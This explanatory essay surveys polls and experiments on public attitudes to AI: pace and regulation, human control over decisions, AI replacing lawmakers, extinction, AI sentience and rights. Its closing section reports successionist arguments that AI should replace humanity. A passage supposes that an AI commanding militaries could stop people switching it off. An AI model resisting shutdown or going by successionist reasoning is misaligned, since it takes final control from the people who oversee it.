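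Other polls that autumn were mainly about speed and regulation. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four positions on what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In AP-NORC's poll, Labow reports, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

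These answers fit a desire for human control, and most respondents in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But someone could want a slower pace to save jobs or to give schools time to adapt. "Stop until safety can be evaluated" is also a weaker demand than it may seem, because it doesn't specify what should happen if an evaluation finds that an AI is dangerous.

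The gap between these results and the 2025 poll is probably due in part to the options respondents were given. According to the Future of Life Institute, 64% of respondents in the 2025 poll supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both, presumably because they thought regulation should follow a pause or because they preferred either to the present situation. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick the position closest to their own, and many who would accept a pause may have preferred to slow down.

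A government could keep AI under human control and still leave most people with no say over it. The public seems to worry about this. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, 69% preferred a statement that AI must not concentrate control in a few hands, while 16% preferred one that accepted such concentration in exchange for faster progress.

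Pollsters have done less research on who people think should hold this power. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies that develop it came fourth. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of the research organisation RAND, surveyed 2,000 American adults about which kinds of organisation they would trust to oversee increasingly powerful AI. They found very strong support for monitoring it and noted that trust had received little attention. Elected politicians may not be the obvious choice, since 39% of AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted neither party when asked which would handle AI better.

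### Human involvement in particular decisions

Some researchers ask people how much humans should be involved in a decision such as whether to release a prisoner. The answers show what people find acceptable from AI roughly as it is now, but not who they think should hold power over society once AI is far more capable.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of Swiss residents, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and one of 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the launch. The surveys used quotas for age, gender and language region, and the results are weighted. Respondents chose which of four levels of human control was best for each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview,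 ending a medical therapy and releasing a prisoner. The table averages their answers over all seven decisions.

| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for human-only decisions changed the most, rising from 18.0% to 25.5%. The fall in support for AI deciding under human supervision was also statistically significant, but the changes in support for AI deciding alone and for AI as an adviser could have been due to chance.

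A human makes the final decision in three of these four arrangements. Together, these three account for 90.1% of answers in 2022 and 92.2% in 2023, so support for human control was already high and had little room to grow. The rise of 7.5 points mostly reflects a change in how many people wanted AI to take part at all, rather than new support for human control.

Answers varied greatly with the decision. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as releasing prisoners and ending therapy. Only about 3% would let AI alone decide when to end a therapy. Respondents demanded less human control over insurance premiums, which matter less and which insurers can correct later, but this demand still rose between the surveys.

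Baumann and colleagues associate the shift with the generative AI boom. This is plausible because media coverage of AI in Switzerland grew sharply and 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT. But the study surveyed people at only two points in time and had no comparison group unexposed to the boom, so other events over those 17 months could have contributed. The researchers also compared the surveys as separate samples, so we can't tell which kinds of people changed their minds.

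The study has a more basic limit as evidence about superintelligence, because respondents were told to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to leave out "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. This was sensible for a study of loans and diagnoses, but it means that people who wanted a human to check a diagnosis were thinking of a machine whose mistakes a doctor might catch, whereas a human checking a superintelligence's work might not catch any.

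American results are similar. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an opt-in survey of 5,154 adults from July and August 2026. It covered five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, who gets a college place, whom to parole and which patients to treat first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. Many people who want humans to keep control use AI themselves, since 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024.

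### Support for AI in place of politicians

One survey seems to contradict all of this. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives results from 1,496 likely American voters under 40, polled around 1 November 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Respondents considered three proposals on the assumption that AI continues to improve.

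| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Revise the Constitution so that an advanced AI determines the rights of individuals and families | 36% | 56% | 9% |
| Let an advanced AI control all of the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths from war | 35% | 56% | 9% |

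These questions come closer to measuring which outcomes people want than most of the polls above do, because they are about who should hold power under a new arrangement. More people opposed each proposal than supported it, but a remarkably high 41% supported taking power from most lawmakers, half of them strongly.

The wording probably increased support for AI. Before the question about lawmakers, respondents read that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. Before the question about rights, they read a similar introduction about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. None of the introductions mentioned anything that AI does badly. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question about lawmakers without its introduction, so its readers couldn't see how the pollster had framed it.

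The available answers also matter. Rasmussen's respondents could support or oppose giving power to AI, but couldn't choose AI that advises lawmakers or that lawmakers can overrule. In the Swiss study, middle options like these received about two-thirds of answers, and only 7% favoured letting AI decide alone. Some of Rasmussen's 41% might have chosen AI advice if they could. They may also trust AI more with public policy than the Swiss would trust it with a prisoner's release, because they were comparing it with politicians they dislike rather than with a judge or a doctor. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute favoured a similar explanation, telling The Washington Times that young voters overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them economically and politically.

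Some people who support AI lawmakers almost certainly also want an off switch. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted a guaranteed off switch. If the same share of Rasmussen's slightly older group did, at least 15% of that group would want both an off switch and an AI that controls most public policy. This is only a rough guide because the two samples differ. Wanting both makes sense. Legislatures often let a central bank set interest rates without asking permission for each decision, but they can pass a law to take that power back. An AI could make most policy on similar terms while humans kept final control.

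The other two proposals are harder to reconcile with final human control. Humans would struggle to reclaim their rights from an AI that decides what those rights are, and an AI that commanded the world's largest militaries could probably stop anyone who tried to switch it off. About a third of these young voters supported such arrangements. This is a real exception to the consensus in the other polls, even if some supporters hadn't thought about how to reverse the decision. It would be useful to repeat the question with a neutral introduction, a sample of all ages, and a separate question on whether humans should be able to take the power back.

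### Control over an AI that is safe and wiser than people

None of these pollsters asked whether humans should keep permanent control over an AI that had proved both safe and wiser than humans, which is the question that matters most for choosing between long-run arrangements. Some people may want control because AI might harm them, and proof of safety would remove that reason. Others may want it because they think humans should govern themselves, even badly. Both groups would agree that the most powerful AI should have an off switch, so their poll answers would look the same.

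One statement in the Future of Life Institute's February poll came close, at least in its wording, to the question of whether humans should keep final control. In that poll, 83% agreed that humanity "must remain in control of AI" and that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to it. The statement set no time limit, but respondents weren't asked to suppose that AI was safe, and many probably had present dangers in mind. It also left open whether humans may delegate a decision permanently, so someone who thinks they may could agree with it and later vote to hand over power forever.

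In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March, 81% of respondents said they would rely on a combination of AI and a human to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Another 14% preferred a human alone, and 3% preferred AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw the result as a sign that people don't trust AI. But a patient who trusted AI completely might still want a human to check for anything it missed. The question also didn't specify who would have final control when the two disagreed, so a person who would always follow the AI could still have chosen the combination.

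Safety may not be people's only concern. In the 2025 poll, 65% called replacing human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI, nearly as many as said the same of extinction. In the 2026 Blue Rose poll, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Neither question specified that the AI would decide well, so some respondents may have objected to bad decisions rather than to humans losing control.

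A pollster could separate these motives with an experiment. Respondents would read about an AI that had advised governments for, say, fifty years, and the pollster would randomly vary how well its advice had turned out. Respondents would then say whether humans should keep the power to overrule the AI and shut it down. If support for that power fell sharply as the AI's record improved, most people would seem to want control for safety, but if support hardly changed, they would seem to value human rule for itself.

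Getting people to accept the story would be difficult. Many already expect humans to lose control of superintelligent AI, and they might assume that an AI with a perfect record was hiding something. Others would disagree about what counts as good advice, such as whether a tax cut is wise. The pollster would need to ask respondents afterwards whether they had believed the AI was safe, and whether it had been wise by their own standards.

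## How bad people judge human extinction to be

Most respondents in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but the poll didn't show why they thought extinction would be bad. Some may have been thinking of billions of deaths, and others of everything humanity would never do. These two groups could disagree about a future in which people gradually choose to stop having children and leave the world to AI, because nobody in that future has to die early.

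### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit separated the two concerns in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He asked which is worse, the step from peace to 99% dead or the step from 99% dead to everyone dead. He expected most people to choose the first. He thought the second was "very much greater", because the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. In a 2025 interview with the AMA Journal of Ethics, the philosopher Émile Torres called positions like Parfit's "further loss views".

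Both concerns put the three outcomes in the same order, so a ranking can't tell them apart, but the sizes of the steps can. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *F* the value of humanity's future, measured in units of one present death. Suppose a catastrophe kills a share *s* of the population and the survivors recover fully. It costs *sN*. Killing the survivors too costs another (1 − *s*)*N*, plus the whole future, *F*. The final step is therefore worse if

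*F* > (2*s* − 1)*N*

With Parfit's 99%, the future must be worth more than 0.98*N* for the final step to be worse. With 80%, the figure that later researchers used, it must be worth more than 0.6*N*, or about 5 billion deaths today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could have 10<sup>16</sup> future lives or more. Anyone who gave each of those lives even a millionth of the weight of a present death would judge the final step worse. People who disagree must be giving future lives almost no weight, doubting that the future will be long or good, doubting that the survivors would recover, or not thinking about the future at all.

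### The 2019 experiments

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The better these people expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51).

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,251 British participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of the question. In the standard version, the outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible, and replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations.

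Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. For the main question, those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then judged which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The question measures a preference about outcomes, but it compares catastrophes rather than long-run arrangements, and no version mentioned AI.

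The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows what share of those who answered the main question found extinction uniquely bad. The χ² columns compare each version with the standard one. If the version made no difference, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time.

| Version | What changed | Britain | χ² | United States | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 23.5% (50 of 213) | – | 18.8% (27 of 144) | – |
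| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 20.1 | 34.6% (55 of 159) | 8.8 |
| Sterilisation | People lose the ability to have children, but nobody is killed | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 23.8 | 28.8% (44 of 153) | 3.6 |
| Reminder | A note asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 30.3 | 39.5% (58 of 147) | 14.1 |
| Utopia | If humanity survives, it has a very long and extremely good future | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 119.3 | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 68.7 |

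Three of the British χ² values differ from those Schubert and colleagues printed (8.8 for zebras, 29.9 for the reminder and 30.3 for utopia), which don't fit the paper's own counts and seem to belong to other comparisons. The corrected values make the evidence stronger. The weakest result is sterilisation in the American sample, which just missed significance (P = 0.059). In both countries, significantly more people found extinction uniquely bad in the utopia version than in the reminder version.

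In a sample of 196 Oxford students, 36.9% found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version and 76.8% did in the utopia version. The reported total across the British, American and student samples is 2,507 people, although the sizes of the separate studies don't quite add up to that.

A final group of 71 people considered reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) the most important cause. The researchers recruited them through the newsletter and related social media groups of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In this group, 85.7% (24 of 28) found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version and 94.6% (35 of 37) did in the utopia version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people most concerned about extinction therefore judge it differently from most of the public, and they may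 mistake public alarm about extinction for agreement with their reasons.

People who gave an unexpected ranking were not asked the main question. This excluded 17% of British participants in the standard version and 22% in the reminder version, as well as 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the standard version, so the groups in the table are not fully comparable. When everyone who took part is counted, the British shares are 19% for the standard version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia, so the exclusions don't explain the shift. But they may have removed some people with unusual views, such as those who would prefer extinction to a ruined world with a few miserable survivors.

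### Why the answers shift

Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims unless something draws their attention to the future. If only the victims count, killing 80% of people already does most of the harm of killing everyone. The immediate harm should matter less in the zebra version, because people may feel less strongly for zebras, and in the sterilisation version, because nobody is killed. The reminder draws attention to the future by mentioning it directly.

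This explanation fits the overall pattern, but the sterilisation results suggest that people consider more than the number of deaths. Even when nobody was killed, 53% of British and 71% of American respondents thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% of people being sterilised was a bigger step than going from 80% to everyone. They may have been counting the people who would lose the chance to have children.

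The reminder also told participants that humanity could recover if 80% died. Someone reading the standard version might have assumed that civilisation would never recover from such a loss, so most of the future would already be gone before the final step. That person could care a great deal about the future and still choose the first step. Some of the shift may therefore come from a change in beliefs about recovery, rather than from people remembering to care about later generations.

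The utopia version described a future without war, crime or sadness, and said that humanity would return to its original size after the 80% catastrophe. It also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the reminder didn't mention. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap of about 26 points between the two versions in Britain comes from the promised happiness and how much from the loss of culture. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. A version with a long but bleak future would have been a useful comparison, since people who care about the quality of the future should then be less likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

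Schubert's blog post, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that lay views "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about the subject. Many answers to the standard version may therefore be non-attitudes. The reminder version is probably the best guide to what people think once they consider the future, because respondents aren't told that the future will be wonderful. On that version, about half of the British respondents and about two in five of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad.

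In both countries, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that others might agree if they reflected more. But people who score well may also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that reflection would change anyone's mind.

### Later studies

The main follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), reports five studies with small or medium-sized opt-in samples. In three of them, participants said whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither.

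| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The share who called extinction bad is about ten points lower than in the 2019 survey, probably in part because that survey had no "neither" option. About a quarter of Americans chose "neither" in the later studies, which is hard to explain if people are simply horrified by billions of deaths. Some of them may have pictured a painless end, or may think that nobody would be left to be upset by it.

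Coleman and colleagues also had participants rate possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. The first two go beyond the immediate victims. This is consistent with the 2019 result, because a list of reasons that mentions future generations prompts people to think about them, much as the reminder did. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

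These studies also measured policy preferences, and the answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Of 185 Americans asked about extinction alone, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

One explanation is that people think extinction is terrible but not likely enough to be the top priority. The median American forecast was a 5% chance this century, and the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. In another experiment, researchers first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This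 cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Training people to multiply an event's probability by its consequences didn't change that ranking either.

Giving a low priority to preventing extinction is therefore weak evidence that people don't think extinction is very bad. This also helps make sense of Jain's poll, in which few of the voters who expected AI to cause extinction made AI a political priority.

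*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found in nine experiments with 5,776 participants that people consider creating new happy people good rather than neutral. This would give them a reason to regret that extinction prevents future lives. The preference may be weak, since the 183 Americans in the 2019 survey gave an average of 4.45 out of 7, just above the midpoint of 4, when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better.

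The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, collected two reviews of the 2022 paper. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only "weak confidence" in its main result because he expected answers to depend on which populations people could choose between. The other reviewer, who was anonymous, pointed out that fewer than half of participants in one experiment recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. This reviewer also doubted whether choices between populations mean much to people who have never had to make one, a doubt that applies to Parfit's question too.

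*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people prefer a long history with few people alive at a time, such as 1 million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one. The researchers see this as a wish for humanity to continue that goes beyond concern for anyone's welfare.

Better samples will come from *The End of the World*, a project by the American research institute ORI that will run nationally representative surveys and experiments until April 2028. The project began in May 2025 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. ORI wants to include people who are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

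### An ending without a catastrophe

Humanity could also end without a catastrophe. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Someone who objects only to the deaths in a catastrophe objects to some ways of going extinct. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a good life, that objection wouldn't apply, even if the last human died in 200 years.

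We can't tell from the 2019 experiments how many people hold that view. The 76.5% of British participants who didn't find extinction uniquely bad in the standard version may well have also disliked the loss of the future, but less than the deaths of 80% of the population. The sterilisation version is closest to a gentle ending, but the sterilisation is sudden and nobody consents to it. Participants in the later studies disliked even painless extinction, which suggests that many people object to more than suffering. But a painless death still cuts a life short, unlike a voluntary end to childbearing.

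Someone who cares about the lost future would object to voluntary human extinction if it left the world empty. If AI minds carried on, whether they objected would depend on what they thought made the future valuable. Parfit described two groups who would share his view. Classical utilitarians care about the total sum of happiness, so they could accept AI minds as a replacement for what was lost, provided those minds were conscious and happy. The other group cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. An AI civilisation might continue the sciences even if it felt nothing, but it is less clear that a society could be just if nobody in it could be wronged.

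A person who wants humanity itself to continue, as the poster suggests many do, might not accept AI minds as successors at all. That depends on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* finds no clear agreement among philosophers. Coleman and colleagues told participants in their 2024 study that extinction means no human being will ever live again. A flourishing AI civilisation without humans would still count as extinction under that definition, but most participants had a deadly catastrophe in mind and probably didn't picture anyone coming after us.

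A variation on Parfit's question could separate these views. Respondents would compare three futures: humanity continues, people choose to die out and conscious AI carries on, or people choose to die out and nothing follows. A bigger perceived loss between the first and second futures than between the second and third would suggest an attachment to humanity in particular, while the reverse would suggest that respondents mainly want somebody to exist. Nobody is killed in any of these futures, so concern for victims couldn't explain the answers.

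Even people who put great value on the future might accept its loss if they got enough in return. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that the best accounts of why extinction is bad rest on lost potential, and that large enough gains for the present generation could offset that loss. By this reasoning, a superintelligence could make up for the absence of later generations by giving everyone alive a very long and happy life. None of these experiments offered participants such a trade.

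## Attitudes to AI systems as members of society or successors

People's views on whether AI minds could make up for the loss of later human generations depend on how much they value those minds. The same question arises if humans survive and live alongside AI systems as fellow members of society. Pollsters have asked only about parts of such a shared society, such as whether an AI that can feel should have legal rights or should be built at all. They have asked almost nothing about AI replacing humanity, which some people in the AI industry now advocate.

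### Rights and bans in the AIMS survey

Most of the polling on a shared society comes from the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. The institute tells respondents that sentience is the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. It surveyed 2,401 American adults in its main waves of 2021 and 2023, 1,099 in a supplement between May and July 2023, and another 1,099 in November and December 2024. It balances its samples against the census, but they aren't probability samples because it recruits people from commercial web panels.

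In 2023, among survey respondents with an opinion, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% supported legal rights for it. But 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The question about respect measures a moral judgement, and the others measure policy preferences. All four percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and they would be lower as shares of all respondents. They also date from ChatGPT's first year, so they may not reflect current attitudes.

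*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on sentient AI in the 2024 wave. Support in the earlier main waves was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Either increase could be due to chance, but the whole rise probably isn't. The 2023 supplement found 69% support, but that figure isn't directly comparable, because the institute surrounded the question with others about the dangers of AI, while the main waves concentrate on how people should treat AI. The gap between the two 2023 figures is almost as large as the rise from 2021 to 2024, so the surrounding questions may affect answers about as much as three years of news about AI.

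Americans' support for legal rights for sentient AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, rising from 37% to 38%. Forecasters had underestimated both this support and support for a ban on developing sentient AI. Before the 2021 survey, users of the prediction website Metaculus expected about 15% of Americans to support legal rights and 24% to support a ban. The actual figures were 37% and 58%.

Many people think sentient AI would deserve respect and also want to ban it. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that 74.9% held the first view and 58% the second, so at least about a third of people with opinions on both questions must have held both. These views are compatible, since someone may oppose building sentient AI precisely because she thinks people would owe it a great deal and wouldn't provide it.

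"Legal rights" could mean protection from torture, or the right to vote and own property. The difference is very important for a long-run arrangement, because humans could ban cruelty to AI and still keep final control, but they might lose that control if AI systems could vote. Respondents may also have pictured only a few AI systems. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola describes a survey of 67 specialists. Their median forecast was that conscious AI would match all 8 billion humans in total capacity for welfare within ten years of first appearing. A person could support rights for a small minority of AI systems but feel differently about a population large enough to outvote humans.

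In the 2023 supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found that people who agreed that AI should be subservient to humans were not clearly more or less likely to see it as a threat or to care about how it is treated. However, people who saw AI as more dangerous tended to care less about how humans treat it. These are correlations, so we can't tell whether warnings about AI make people less sympathetic to it.

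YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?* reports that 53% of respondents in Britain thought humans have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat such an AI well. People may not expect humanity to meet this responsibility. In the first two main AIMS waves, respondents forecast whether humans would exploit AI labour, treat AI cruelly or work to reduce its unhappiness, and *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (2025) describes their answers as mixed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025, but the latest published results seem to be from 2024.

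People may also want to treat AI decently without believing that it can feel anything. Caviola told PRISM about an experiment he did with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis, in which Americans talked to a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious. In each of three rounds, participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button to "harm" it, after which it begged them to stop. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, but on average they pressed the button only about 1.4 times out of three. Many said they didn't want to be the sort of person who does that.

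Five cents is a small incentive, and the researchers had told participants that experts couldn't rule out real suffering. Even so, the result suggests that some of the support for respecting AI comes from how people want to behave, rather than from a belief that AI is a member of society. Someone with that motive might condemn cruelty to AI without wanting to give it any power.

### Autonomy and sentience

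An AI that shared our society might make its own decisions, have feelings, or both. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested the two traits separately in four experiments with 2,702 Americans from Prolific. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. When a cool breeze entered the room, the autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations, while the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure. In other versions, Corion couldn't do these things. Everyone then read that Corion had to work overtime after taking the blame for a mistake.

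Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 used all four combinations of the two, and Experiment 4 dropped the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience". Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how much they agreed with various statements, for example that AI deserves respect. The table gives the increase in each rating in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximations, calculated as 2√(*F*/*df*), where *F* is the published test statistic and *df* is its error degrees of freedom.

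| Experiment | People | Autonomy: threat | Sentience: threat | Autonomy: moral concern | Sentience: moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested | 0.44 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 | Not tested | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No clear effect | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No clear effect | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening each time, although the effect was small in the largest experiment. Sentience made it seem more threatening only in Experiment 2, where participants learned nothing about Corion's autonomy. Those who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as far more autonomous, so they may have feared the autonomy they inferred. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made it seem more threatening.

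Sentience and autonomy both increased moral concern. Sentience had the larger effect in Experiment 3, but the two effects were similar in size in Experiment 4, and autonomy had the larger effect when the researchers tested each trait alone. In Experiment 4, participants showed the least concern when Corion had neither trait, and not clearly more concern when it had both traits than when it had one.

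So autonomy makes people both warier of AI and more inclined to treat it well. This complicates a shared society, because a full member would presumably make its own decisions. People could meet a sentient AI's moral claims by treating it kindly while keeping it under control. But an autonomous AI's claims might include being left to act on its own, which is what people fear about it.

Corion's autonomy had no effect on support for bans on advanced AI and human enhancement, while its sentience increased support in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. This isn't very surprising, since a story about one office assistant gives people little reason to change their views on policy. We can also learn less about superintelligence from the experiments, because its autonomy would be much more dangerous than Corion's.

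The use of Prolific matters too. When the Sentience Institute gave the 2024 AIMS survey to 1,510 people from that platform, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in its main sample. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, and that differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gap. Random assignment still makes the comparisons within each Corion experiment fair, but the effects might be larger or smaller in the general public.

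### Humans and robots that look the same

Some people might accept AI systems as members of society only if they seemed human enough. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people still prefer humans to robots that look perfectly human. "Speciesism" means giving beings different moral worth because of their species. The researchers showed participants a photograph of a person and told some that it showed a human and others an advanced robot. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

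| Study | What participants rated | Told "human" | Told "robot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comfort with interacting | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| 2 | Comfort with shopping at its pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| 3 | Service at a health shop | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| 5 | Service at a shop | 6.44 | 5.67 |

The researchers kept the robot's and the human's appearance the same throughout. In Study 3, they also told participants that the robots would move like humans, pass as human in long conversations and do everything human employees can do at work. Participants still preferred the human by about a point and a half. In Study 5, some participants first rated the employee believing it was human, then rated it again after learning it was a robot. Their second ratings were about as low as those of people who had known from the start.

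But the researchers couldn't make participants believe that the human and the robot had the same inner life. In the pharmacy study, participants rated the human 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the robot 1.68. In Study 3, the gap in service ratings disappeared once the analysis accounted for beliefs about biology and inner qualities such as consciousness and empathy. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities because they want to favour their own species. Another explanation is that participants sincerely think only living things can be conscious, and feel more comfortable with someone conscious. Some philosophers share this view of consciousness, and nobody has shown that they are wrong.

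Study 4 supports the idea that beliefs about robot consciousness affect how comfortable people are with robots. Participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard the case for robot minds were more comfortable shopping in a store with robot staff (5.11 against 3.88), even though they thought robots did more to blur the line between humans and machines. Every group watched a video, so we can't tell which lecture changed people's minds.

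Study 6 is better evidence that people deny that robots have mental abilities when it is convenient. Participants who read that humans would use robots for deadly work thought the robots were less able to understand that they were being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. This is worrying for a society shared with AI systems because people might attribute less mental ability to these systems when there is more to gain from exploiting them.

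The preference for humans wasn't universal. Before Study 5, participants rated statements, including one that robots will always count morally for less than humans. The 35% who scored lowest on this scale rated the human and the robot about equally. All of these ratings are about comfort and service, not long-run arrangements, so a person who avoids robot pharmacists might still support rights for robots.

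### The argument for AI successors

Successionists also accuse people of speciesism for wanting humans to stay in charge. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page made this accusation against Elon Musk in 2015 because Musk opposed letting digital minds take over. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would one day seek their own fortunes while humans, like aged parents, faded away.

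Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thought we should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of moral value that humans can't imagine. He thought it was silly to preserve the species as it is now, and objected to tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes".

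Some others at the symposium hoped to upgrade humans or merge them with AI. A researcher from a major AI company accepted that no humans might survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from human writing. Unlike Faggella's argument, which is about consciousness, this one could also apply to an AI that felt nothing but had inherited our writing. A more cautious version of successionism holds that humans should try to survive, but that if a plague or climate change made that impossible, it would be better for artificial successors to carry on what we value than for nothing to do so.

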